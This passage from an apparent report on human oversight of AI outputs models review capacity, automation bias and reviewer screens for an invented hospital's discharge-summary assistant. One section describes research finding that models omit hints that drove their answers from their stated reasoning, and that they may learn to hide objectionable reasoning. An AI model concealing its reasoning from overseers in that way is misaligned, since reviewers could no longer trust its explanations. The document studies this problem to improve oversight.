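*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to ask how thorough the search for harm was. Epidemiologists account for this in their calculations because their tests miss some infections. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* calculates the chance of a true positive by multiplying the infection rate by the share of infections the test detects. If reviewers catch 70% of errors and raise no false alarms, the equation becomes (1 − 0.7p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, and the limit rises to about 1.4%. In a hospital that sends out 400 summaries a day, that is nearly six serious errors a day.

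Tighter limits quickly add to the reading time. The reviewers would have to read almost 4,300 summaries without finding an error to bring the limit down to 0.1%, which would take both of them about 36 days. Even then they could not claim that the assistant makes no errors. As *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out, proving that a population is free of a disease would require a perfect test of every member.

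These limits hold only if the sample is random and the error rate is stable. If the supplier updates the assistant halfway through, the 300 summaries come from two different systems. The limit is also much higher for small groups of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works within subgroups. If 30 of the 300 patients had kidney failure, the limit for them would be about 10%, or 14% after allowing for missed errors.

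### A company that doubled its output

Software companies provide some of the best evidence of what happens when review capacity runs short, because their systems record who checked what. Programmers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which colleagues can examine before anyone merges them. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

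The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, and subtracted the change among other developers at the company whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. But reviewers had to handle all the extra work, whether or not AI caused it.

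Total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing rose 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the count understates the extra reading.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
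| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all the human review that disappeared was review with written comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number he or she approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, but reviewers with twice the load are unlikely to have read everything as carefully as before.

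Before the surge, the slowest tenth of the company's pull requests that received a human review with comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Reviewers had not become any faster, but the company kept up by letting more pull requests skip this kind of review, so waiting times for pull requests as a whole recovered much better.

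Revert rates nevertheless stayed flat. A revert undoes an earlier change, often because that change caused trouble. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. In the following two weeks, these developers opened more bug fixes, but their new features rose to about the same extent, which suggests that they were simply busier.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the missing human comments had been preventing many failures that show up within days, the share of changes reverted should have risen. But somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, so these figures don't include security holes that nobody has exploited yet, or code that works today but will be hard to change next year. Because the total grew much larger, a flat share also means more reverts. The automated reviewers may have caught some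 of what people no longer looked for, and the study cannot separate their contribution. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out that quality suffered.

The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so its gains in output were probably larger than most companies can expect. The revert rate's weakness as a measure applies more widely. For example, the invented hospital might be reassured by a steady number of complaints from family doctors, even though a doctor who does not know about a patient's penicillin allergy cannot complain that the summary left it out.

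### How people review AI-written code

At that company, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to receive a human review as other work by the same developer in the same month. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell across the whole company, which suggests reviewers were overloaded rather than especially trusting of AI. Results from studies of public software projects vary more, partly because the studies count different things as review.

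Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review. In projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, however, 71% of the AI-written ones received some review, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. Many of the reviewers were AI agents. Based on the paper's counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

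Among reviewed pull requests, humans alone reviewed 8% of the AI-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written work were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written work. The remaining comments include brief remarks such as "thanks", so not all of them are evidence of a careful check.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, started from the same collection of AI-written pull requests and found a much wider gap. They excluded feedback from AI bots and from the submitter. Of the merged pull requests that a person had written with AI, 79% received no other review or comment, compared with 20% of those written without AI. But when an AI agent submitted the work under its own account, only about 1% received no human response.

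The counting method may explain part of this contrast. A developer who comments on AI-assisted work she submitted herself does not count as an outside reviewer. If she asks an agent to submit the work and then comments on it, she may count as one, although she has the same stake in it. The tasks may also have differed. Gao and colleagues suggest that people used AI for easy jobs that needed little checking, but they did not test this.

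Reviewers describe themselves as stricter than these records suggest. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said that they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones and were more likely to withhold approval if they remained unsure. The survey and the records could both be accurate, since a reviewer may hold the work she examines to a high standard and never open the rest.

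*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of the same size about how reviewers decide what to open. Respondents wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it later. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, so the time the developer saved becomes extra work for the reviewer. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase, but it did find that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

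A person can also review a pull request without looking at the part that matters. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines 2,870 pull requests that changed the instruction files telling coding agents how to behave. In 69% of them, the instructions were part of a larger code change, and 67% added a new file, so the reviewer had no earlier version to compare it with. The paper calls reviews that never address the instructions "review hollowing". A hospital could have the same problem if a reviewer corrects the wording of a summary without opening the medication chart. The hospital should therefore record what she checked as well as whether she approved the draft.

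### Sending the riskiest work to reviewers

The risk score in the invented hospital raised the daily catch from 1.7 errors to 4.5, but only on the assumption that it put 80% of the errors in front of the reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of AI in public services, shows how fragile such an assumption can be. Yorke had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in such things as whether the prompt gave examples or asked the model to reason first. All eight had almost the same accuracy, 68% to 70%, when judged against labels from human coders.

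Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight set-ups, sending an answer to a human reviewer if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. The rule selected between 0.9% and 41% of the answers, depending on the set-up. In a hospital with 400 summaries a day, reviewers would receive between four and 164 summaries, and they can manage 120.

With the standard set-up, the rule selected 36% of the answers. Accuracy among the rest was 84%, compared with 70% overall, which implies that the reviewers would have received about 65% of the errors. If the hospital's score did no better, its reviewers would catch about 3.6 errors a day instead of 4.5. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule selected only 0.9% of the answers and hardly any of the errors.

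Yorke took each score from a selected position in the model's output, and when the model reasons first, that position may come before the final answer. The failure may therefore come from how Yorke extracted the score, so it does not prove that reasoning makes models overconfident. Yorke also did not observe any reviewers. But a hospital could easily make the same mistake after a routine change to a prompt, and its reviewers might notice only that they had less work.

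Reviewers can also select work by running several versions of the system and checking the cases on which the versions disagree. In Yorke's experiment, the eight set-ups disagreed on 24% of the questions, which contained just under half of the standard set-up's errors. The rest were among 191 questions on which all eight gave the same label and the human coders gave another. Some of those human labels may be wrong, but versions of one model clearly share many errors, which comparing them will not expose.

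Breast-cancer screening shows that routing by risk can work. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,915 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group, with no significant increase in false positives.

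The trial doesn't justify leaving 280 summaries unread, because every scan still had at least one human reader. The software also helped the radiologists interpret the scans, so routing alone may not explain the better results. The researchers could also find out what the readers had missed by counting the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. There were 12% fewer of these in the AI group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, although the difference was not statistically significant.

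The hospital needs a similar check on its own score. For example, its reviewers could spend ten hours a day on the riskiest summaries and two hours on 20 drawn at random from the rest. After 15 days they would have read 300 summaries rated low-risk. Finding no serious errors in them would be only limited reassurance, because there could be about a one-in-three chance of that even if the low-risk group contained 1.6 serious errors a day.

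Risky summaries may also take longer to read. A patient with 14 medicines is more likely to have a dosing error in her summary, and the reviewer has more doses to compare. If the riskiest summaries take nine minutes each, 12 hours is enough for only 80 of them.

### Limiting the volume instead

Naito is mainly concerned with institutions that accept work from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. AI makes submissions easier to produce, so the load on reviewers can grow by a percentage each year. Hiring usually adds roughly the same number of people each year, so the load eventually outgrows the staff. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left, which is why Naito prefers to limit submissions.

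The institution then has to decide what to admit. Naito argues that it should do this without judging content, because an AI judge could make the kind of errors that the review exists to catch, while human judges would use up the time that the limit is supposed to save. The proposal has three parts:

- A score estimates how much work a submission will cause, using only things a computer can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references.
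- A cap limits the hours that reviewers spend in each period, however much arrives.
- Anyone who exceeds a personal allowance or the score threshold pays for each extra submission with his or her own time, for instance by waiting at an office that checks identity.

The institution calculates the score by dividing each count by the median for past submissions, replacing any result below 1 with 1, and multiplying the results. With equal weights, an application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 8. One with ten times the median number of claims but very few pages and references scores 10, because its low page and reference counts each become 1 and so don't reduce the score.

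The cap protects reviewers but does not guarantee prompt decisions. If more work keeps arriving than the cap allows, the queue grows until the institution turns some work away. Submitters will also look for ways around the score. When the European Patent Office introduced extra fees for long lists of claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In Naito's simulations, the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. If submitters learned to defeat the score within about six years, the full design did better in fewer than half of the runs. Nobody has tried the design, and the simulations rest on assumed values.

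Naito also admits that waiting is hardest on people who are disabled, poor or live far from an office, while rich applicants can pay others to wait for them. Naito uses waiting only to show that such a mechanism is possible, and does not recommend it as it stands. The most durable part of the proposal is a much simpler limit on how many submissions each verified person can make.

The argument applies less well to the invented hospital. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls its own caseload and extra supervision may keep up with it. The invented hospital discharges about 400 patients a day however easy drafting becomes. Hiring more reviewers could therefore solve its problem permanently, unless managers also start using the assistant for clinic letters and referrals.

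### Choosing what to give up

The hospital cannot hold back every summary until somebody has read it, because the queue would grow by 280 a day. After five days, the reviewers would be nearly 12 days behind. The table compares the hospital's other options, using the same error rate, detection rate and risk score as before.

| Option | What the hospital does | Assistant's serious errors reaching family doctors each day | How it can fail |
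|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Reviewers read 120 summaries at random | 6.3 | Most errors are in the unread part |
| Route by risk | Reviewers read the 120 riskiest | 3.5 | The score misses errors, or stops working after an update |
| Add reviewers | Seven reviewers read all 400 | 2.4 | Qualified people are costly and scarce, and still miss errors |
| Slow the flow | The assistant drafts only 120, and reviewers read them all | 0.7 | Doctors must write the other 280 |
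| Narrow the use | The assistant drafts only the 280 least risky, and reviewers read 120 of those at random | 1.1 | Doctors must write the hardest 120, and managers may gradually widen the use again |

Slowing the flow and narrowing the use look best partly because the table leaves out the doctors' own errors. If doctors make a serious error in 2% of the summaries they write, the 280 unreviewed ones contain 5.6 errors. Adding the assistant's 0.7 gives 6.3, the same as random sampling. On the same assumption, narrowing the use leads to 3.5 errors, the same as routing by risk. Doctors may well make serious errors in more than 2% of the hardest cases. The hospital therefore needs to know how often its doctors make mistakes before it can tell whether using the assistant less would make patients safer.

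The invented hospital would do best to add reviewers if it can find and pay five more qualified people. Otherwise, it should send reviewers the riskiest summaries, plus a small random sample to check the risk score. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which work may go out without human review, and the hospital should also decide what happens when capacity drops. If one of its two reviewers is ill, the other can properly check only 60 summaries. That reviewer will probably try to read faster unless managers have already agreed which of the remaining 340 can go out unread and which a doctor must write.

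## What to show reviewers so that they can judge an output

Reviewers with the right expertise and enough time can still approve wrong outputs, partly because they see the AI's answer from the start. The other information on the screen can make an error easier or harder to catch.

### Why competent reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias leads people into two kinds of error. Reviewers make an error of commission when they approve a wrong dose because the assistant wrote it, and an error of omission when they never look for a penicillin allergy because the draft doesn't mention it.

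Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and found it in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. They concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. In their account, people become complacent about an automated task when other work competes for their attention, and simple practice does not cure this. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers are expected to stay aware of automation bias, but a hospital should not expect a warning in a training course to protect its patients.

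The effect has been large in some medical studies. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. If the invented hospital's reviewers failed as often, their detection rate would be 52% to 67%, rather than the 70% assumed so far. In another study it cites, compared with working alone, physicians read electrocardiograms more accurately when a computer gave them correct advice, but far less accurately when the advice was wrong.

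### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system getting worse. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the system advising them had been 96% accurate in validation. But the researchers had edited the advice by hand so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

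Half the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard the recording. The other half first classified the recording themselves, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Everyone could replay the recordings as often as they liked, so a shortage of time is unlikely to explain the results.

Participants' accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Each recording had only two possible answers, so on the last ten they gave the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time. They would have misjudged some of those recordings without advice. But in the group that judged first, unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, and accuracy with the AI was below it in each of the last three blocks.

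The participants would have done better on the first ten recordings by always following the AI, which would have given them a score of 90%, and better later in the experiment by ignoring it. Their performance was well short of what Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

Only six of the 48 participants reported the decline unprompted. When asked directly, 18 said they had noticed it. The group that judged first also lost confidence in their own initial classifications, although these had not become less accurate. Their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

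The trial has limits. Eighteen of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, although experience did not affect the results. Nobody examined a patient or saw a full record. The blocks always came in the same order, so the researchers cannot rule out order effects or say how much of the final drop the mismatched pictures caused. The decline was also far steeper than most hospitals will see. The invented hospital's assistant makes a serious error in only 2% of its drafts. Such rare errors may be harder to guard against, because a reviewer who has just read 40 good drafts has little reason to expect a bad one.

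Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). The losses came in decision tasks, and the combination did much better in tasks where people created content. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Adding explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference overall.

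### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Having reviewers commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's output should stop them from using its answer as their starting point. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing.

Schlicker and colleagues expected participants to do better if they judged before seeing the AI's advice, but those who judged first did no better overall. On the last ten recordings, they scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. The two groups' performance changed differently over the four blocks (*p* = 0.037), but a rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 27 percentage points for the final gap. The trial therefore does not support judging first, but it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm.

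Earlier results were also mixed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with several kinds of cognitive forcing, such as making people wait before they could see the AI's explanation. Participants accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, but also less of its correct advice. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which suggests that a hospital should not choose a screen by asking reviewers which they prefer.

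Judging first also takes time. For a discharge summary, the reviewer would have to list the essential facts before opening the draft. If this added two minutes to the usual six, the invented hospital's two reviewers could check 90 summaries a day instead of 120. Their detection rate would have to rise from 70% to 93% for them to catch as many errors in a random selection as before.

On present evidence, the hospital should not require this for every summary. It could reasonably require it for a small share, because Schlicker and colleagues think making independent assessments may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills.

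### When an explanation is worth reading

Designers often hope that an AI's explanation of its answer will help reviewers spot mistakes. Whether it does depends largely on whether checking the answer with the explanation takes less effort than redoing the task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat reliance on AI as a choice between doing the task alone, verifying the AI's answer and accepting it unchecked. Often without realising it, people weigh each option's drawbacks, such as time and mental effort, against its benefits, such as a reward for being right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will skip it and accept the answer.

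The invented hospital shows how little reward a reviewer can get from everyday checking. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error and she catches 70% of those errors, she has to read about 71 randomly drawn summaries for each one she catches (1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7)), which takes about seven hours at six minutes each. The patient whose dose she corrects benefits greatly, but she spends most of the day checking without finding a serious error.

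Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced this overreliance. Explanations that were easier to follow and higher pay for correct answers each reduced it further. In the last study, people also placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or came with a hard maze.

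These results suggest that, contrary to some earlier researchers' fears, overreliance is not a fixed feature of human thinking. They also fit Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about training, since a lecture on automation bias doesn't reduce the effort of checking. But much of a reviewer's work is less clear-cut than a maze, which has an answer anyone can verify by following a line.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. It compares useful explanations to what computer scientists call certificates, which are pieces of evidence that make an answer easy to check. For example, a colouring can serve as a certificate that 20 points in a network can each have one of three colours without any connected points matching. There are about 3.5 billion ways to colour the points (3²⁰), but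 anyone who receives a proposed colouring can check it by looking once at each connection. Similarly, a person can check a highlighted path through a maze without having to solve the maze.

The evidence in such explanations lets a reviewer check what the assistant wrote, but doesn't show her what it left out. Similarly, a path that runs into a wall is proven wrong, but that doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

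Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier research by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they outperformed both, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and could see how each study turned out. Five successes are also too few to show that a verifiable explanation is enough by itself.

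The table applies the test to four things that the invented hospital might put on the screen.

| Kind of explanation | Example beside a dose in the draft | Is checking cheaper than redoing the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: the parts of the input that most influenced the output | The screen highlights "kidney failure" in the notes | Rarely, because the reviewer still has to work out the right dose |
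| Stated reasoning: the model's own account in words | "Reduced because of poor kidney function" | Sometimes, if she can look up each step |
| Confidence score: a number for how likely the output is to be right | "93% confident" | No, though she may use it to decide what to check first |
| Link to source evidence: the passage that supports a statement | A click opens the prescription | Usually, for what the draft contains |

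### Highlighted words and confidence scores

Many early studies seemed to show that explanations helped, but the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. The help raised human accuracy, but people may just have learned to agree with the AI, which was still more accurate on its own.

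Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that each had a real chance to correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in a review or a written argument for an answer. Some of the explanations came from AI and others from human experts.

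People with AI help outperformed both people alone and AI alone on every task. But those who saw explanations did not do significantly better than those who saw only the answer and the confidence score. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. This is a bad tradeoff for a hospital reviewer, whose job is to catch the wrong answers.

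Highlighting can also distract reviewers from the evidence that matters. In one beer review, a reader who stopped at the highlighted first sentence could miss the negative ending. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues found that highlighting the words supporting each verdict made people less likely to accept wrong answers, probably because they then considered the alternative. The researchers then tested explaining the alternative only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy.

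Attributions show what influenced a model, and Fok and Weld explain why this does little to help a reviewer judge a single case. If the highlighted words match her expectations, they confirm what she already thought. If they don't, she may explain the difference away. She will only occasionally notice something so odd that she rejects the answer. Attributions may still help an engineer trace a fault to its cause.

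*The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" and structured procedures for overriding the AI to reduce automation bias. The procedures are sensible, but a dashboard full of highlighted words could make the bias worse. Before adopting a dashboard, a hospital should ask what its reviewers will be able to verify with it.

Confidence scores did comparatively well in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, and they take almost no time to read. They are mainly useful for deciding what to check first. A reviewer with six minutes might reasonably begin with the two doses with the lowest scores, but she can't tell from the scores whether either dose is right. Yorke's experiment with questions to British prime ministers also showed how much such scores can shift when the prompt changes. A single score for a whole summary would be even less useful, since one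 wrong dose among 30 correct statements might hardly change it.

### How far to trust the model's own reasoning

Language models can explain themselves in sentences, and many now write out long reasoning before they answer. An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model reached its output. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and comparing the model's answers with and without it. Models often switch to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their explanations. How often they mention it varies widely between models and kinds of hint.

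Written reasoning tends to be more informative when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps. When the model could have produced the answer without them, the steps may do little more than justify it. If developers reward a model during training for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to leave out the objectionable parts without changing its behavior. Many products also show users only a condensed version of the reasoning.

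A suspicious step in the reasoning is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of one is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. This matters most in a system review, where the reviewer wants to know whether the assistant will treat the next patient the same way.

Fok and Weld argue, mostly rightly, that when someone reviews a single summary, it is largely irrelevant whether the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its output. Suppose the assistant writes that it halved a dose because the patient's latest kidney result was below the limit in the hospital's drug guide. The reviewer can look up the result and the limit. If both are as stated and the guide calls for half the dose, the dose is right, however the model arrived at it. If the assistant writes only that it "adjusted the dose in line with the clinical picture", the reviewer has nothing to look up, even if the sentence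 honestly describes what the model did.

The results that Fok and Weld collected fit this distinction. Written reasons helped people answer trivia questions and questions about Wikipedia articles, where a quoted fact can show whether an answer is right. They did not help people predict share prices or answer questions about a long document. In the document study, a participant who wanted to be sure might have had to read much of the text anyway.

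Fluent reasoning also gives the reviewer more to read, and what she reads is a case for the answer she is supposed to doubt. The hospital would do better to ask the assistant for short, checkable statements of fact than for a persuasive paragraph.

### Linking each statement to its source

Lawyers have a problem much like the hospital's. Before a trial, they question witnesses under oath in depositions, and a single transcript can run to hundreds of pages. An AI summary saves them from reading it all, but they have to check whether the summary is accurate. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype built to help them do so.

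The tool first uses a language model to list the key facts in the transcript, each with the page and line numbers where the witness said it. It then compares the summary with this list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. Finally, it checks whether each citation in the summary is accurate and whether the cited passage is enough to support the statement. The lawyer can click on a citation to see the testimony before deciding what to change.

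One of their examples shows why a link alone is not enough. A summary put the value of a life insurance policy at $10 million and cited a passage in the deposition. In that passage, the witness mentioned $10 million but did not say that the money was life insurance. The tool marked the citation as accurate but insufficient. A lawyer in a hurry might have clicked on the link, seen the right number and accepted the claim.

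The list of missing facts is the most valuable part for anyone worried about errors of omission, because it gives the reviewer facts to check that the summary does not contain. But a language model compiles the list and can miss facts too. If it overlooks an important answer on page 212, the list will omit that answer, and the lawyer may take the short list as a sign that the summary is complete.

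Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines, and they report no tests with users. They cite earlier research in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and cut their editing time. But a reviewer can trust a summary more and edit it faster without catching more errors.

Suppose that links to the record cut the time for each check at the invented hospital from six minutes to four. The two reviewers could then read 180 summaries a day instead of 120. At a detection rate of 70%, they would catch about 2.5 serious errors a day in a random selection, up from 1.7. Now suppose that half the serious errors are omissions, and that the reviewers follow the links so closely that they miss all of these. Their detection rate would fall to 35%, and they would catch only about 1.3 serious errors a day, fewer than without the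 links. The links would increase the number of errors caught only if the detection rate stayed above about 47%.

### What better screens did for eight tutors

Reviewers also have to keep working carefully for months, and few experiments measure whether they do. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for a three-month lecture period. An AI assistant helped 159 statistics students with exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved.

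The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and they did not know whether their comments had any effect. In week nine, the researchers gave them an improved screen that let them filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' comments so far, so that the tutors could see a result.

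The tutors liked choosing what to read and valued the contact with colleagues, but they remained unsure whether their comments mattered, because there had been only one change in three months. Faas and colleagues conclude that no screen can make up for corrections that don't affect the system's behaviour. The invented hospital should therefore tell its reviewers whether the supplier has fixed the errors they report.

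The tutors also lacked a common standard. One tutor noticed having treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. A screen can display a standard or show reviewers where they disagree, but somebody in charge has to set the standard.

The study covered only eight people, who used the new screen for about three weeks, and it measured how they experienced the work, not how many faults they found. The tutors liked the filter most, but they used it partly to pick conversations that interested them. If hospital reviewers did the same, they would undo the selection by risk and bias the random sample.

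*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, which reports earlier workshops by an overlapping team, gives a better idea of what reviewers want to know before they start. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline cases. Participants asked for a clear description of their task and information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

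### A specification for the hospital reviewer's screen

For the invented hospital, these findings suggest a screen that shows the patient's record beside the draft and leaves out most of what suppliers usually call explanations.

| Part of the screen | Specification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | Shows current medicines, allergies, diagnoses, kidney function and unfinished tests, copied directly from the record and including earlier admissions | The reviewer does not depend on the assistant's choice of evidence |
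| Missing items | Lists every allergy and current medicine in the record that the draft does not mention | Links cannot reveal an omission |
| Draft with links | Opens the dated entry behind each dose, allergy and diagnosis, with the surrounding text | She can compare a statement with its source in seconds |
| Statements without a source | Carry the plain label "no source found" | She knows where she has to search for herself |
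| Confidence | Shows no overall score, green tick or advertised accuracy | A reassuring number may make her doubt her own judgement |
| Stated reasoning | Stays hidden unless somebody is investigating a fault | It takes time to read and argues for the draft |
| Decision | Offers "approve", "correct", "send back" and "cannot judge", all equally quick, and records which doses and allergies she checked | Approving should not be the easiest way to finish |
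| Notices | Show the hospital's definition of a serious error, the assistant's typical mistakes, its latest update and what happened to her recent corrections | She knows what to look for and whether her work has any effect |

The list of missing items should come from simple matching rules wherever possible, so that it does not miss the same things as the assistant. These rules work well for medicines and allergies that staff have entered in the proper fields. They will miss a penicillin allergy mentioned only in a four-year-old note, so the screen also needs a search of older notes for words such as "allergy", "reaction" and "rash". If the search fails or the notes are unavailable, the screen should show this instead of an empty list.

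The software can still use a risk score to choose which summaries to send for review, but it should hide the score from the reviewers. Their queue also includes a few randomly chosen low-risk summaries, which they might read less carefully if they knew which ones they were. The software should also count both reviewers' corrections together and alert a manager when the total rises. The heart-sound trial gives little reason to expect that either reviewer would notice a gradual decline on her own.

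The reviewer should begin with the record and the missing items, while her attention is fresh, and then follow the links through the draft. The hospital should keep allowing six minutes for each summary until it has measured how long a proper check takes with the new screen. It should also compare detection rates on the old and new screens before adopting the new one, because most of the evidence behind the design comes from people judging mazes, beer reviews and heart sounds.

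## Tools for finding the cause of a fault

Correcting wrong doses one at a time does not remove their cause. Suppose one fault in the invented hospital's assistant causes one of its eight serious errors each day, or 365 a year. Reviewers who check 30% of summaries at random and catch 70% of the errors in them would correct about 77 of these and miss the other 288. Fixing the fault would prevent all 365. Knowing the cause would also help the hospital identify which of the summaries already sent need correcting.

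Debugging, a part of system review, means tracing a fault from its symptom to its cause in the data, the model, the prompt, a tool or the surrounding software. For example, a clinician can usually recognise a wrong dose, but finding out where it came from takes technical skill and access that she rarely has.

### From a wrong dose to its cause

In this invented case, a draft for the family doctor lists a patient's daily dose of ramipril, a blood-pressure medicine, as 10 mg. The right dose is 5 mg, because a ward doctor halved it on the third day of the stay. The 10 mg figure comes from the admission note, which was out of date by the time the patient went home.

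The engineer first tries to reproduce the fault by running the same version of the assistant on the record as it stood at the time. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so she runs it 20 times and gets the wrong dose in 14. She will need that 70% rate when she tests a repair. If the repair did nothing, each run would still have a 30% chance of being correct, and three correct runs in a row would happen less than 3% of the time (0.3³). If the fault appeared in only one run in ten, she would need 29 correct runs in a row to bring that chance below 5% (0.9²⁹).

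Next, she reduces the fault to a minimal case. The patient's record contains 64 documents, and she repeatedly removes some and reruns the assistant to find the smallest set that still produces the error. If one document were enough, halving the set six times would find it. But she needs two: the admission note with the old dose and the chart entry with the new one, because 10 mg would be the right answer if the assistant had only the admission note. Halving can separate such a pair, so she also has to try removing smaller pieces. Software engineers have automated this kind of search and call it delta debugging. She can read the minimal case in a minute and send it to the supplier without sharing the whole record.

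She then finds the faulty part of the assistant by checking what each part passes to the next. The model sends a query to a search tool, which returns documents, and the model then writes the draft. In the 14 wrong runs, the model searched only "notes", so it never received the chart entry. In the six correct runs, it searched both "notes" and "charts". Telling the model to be more careful with doses would therefore have been a poor fix.

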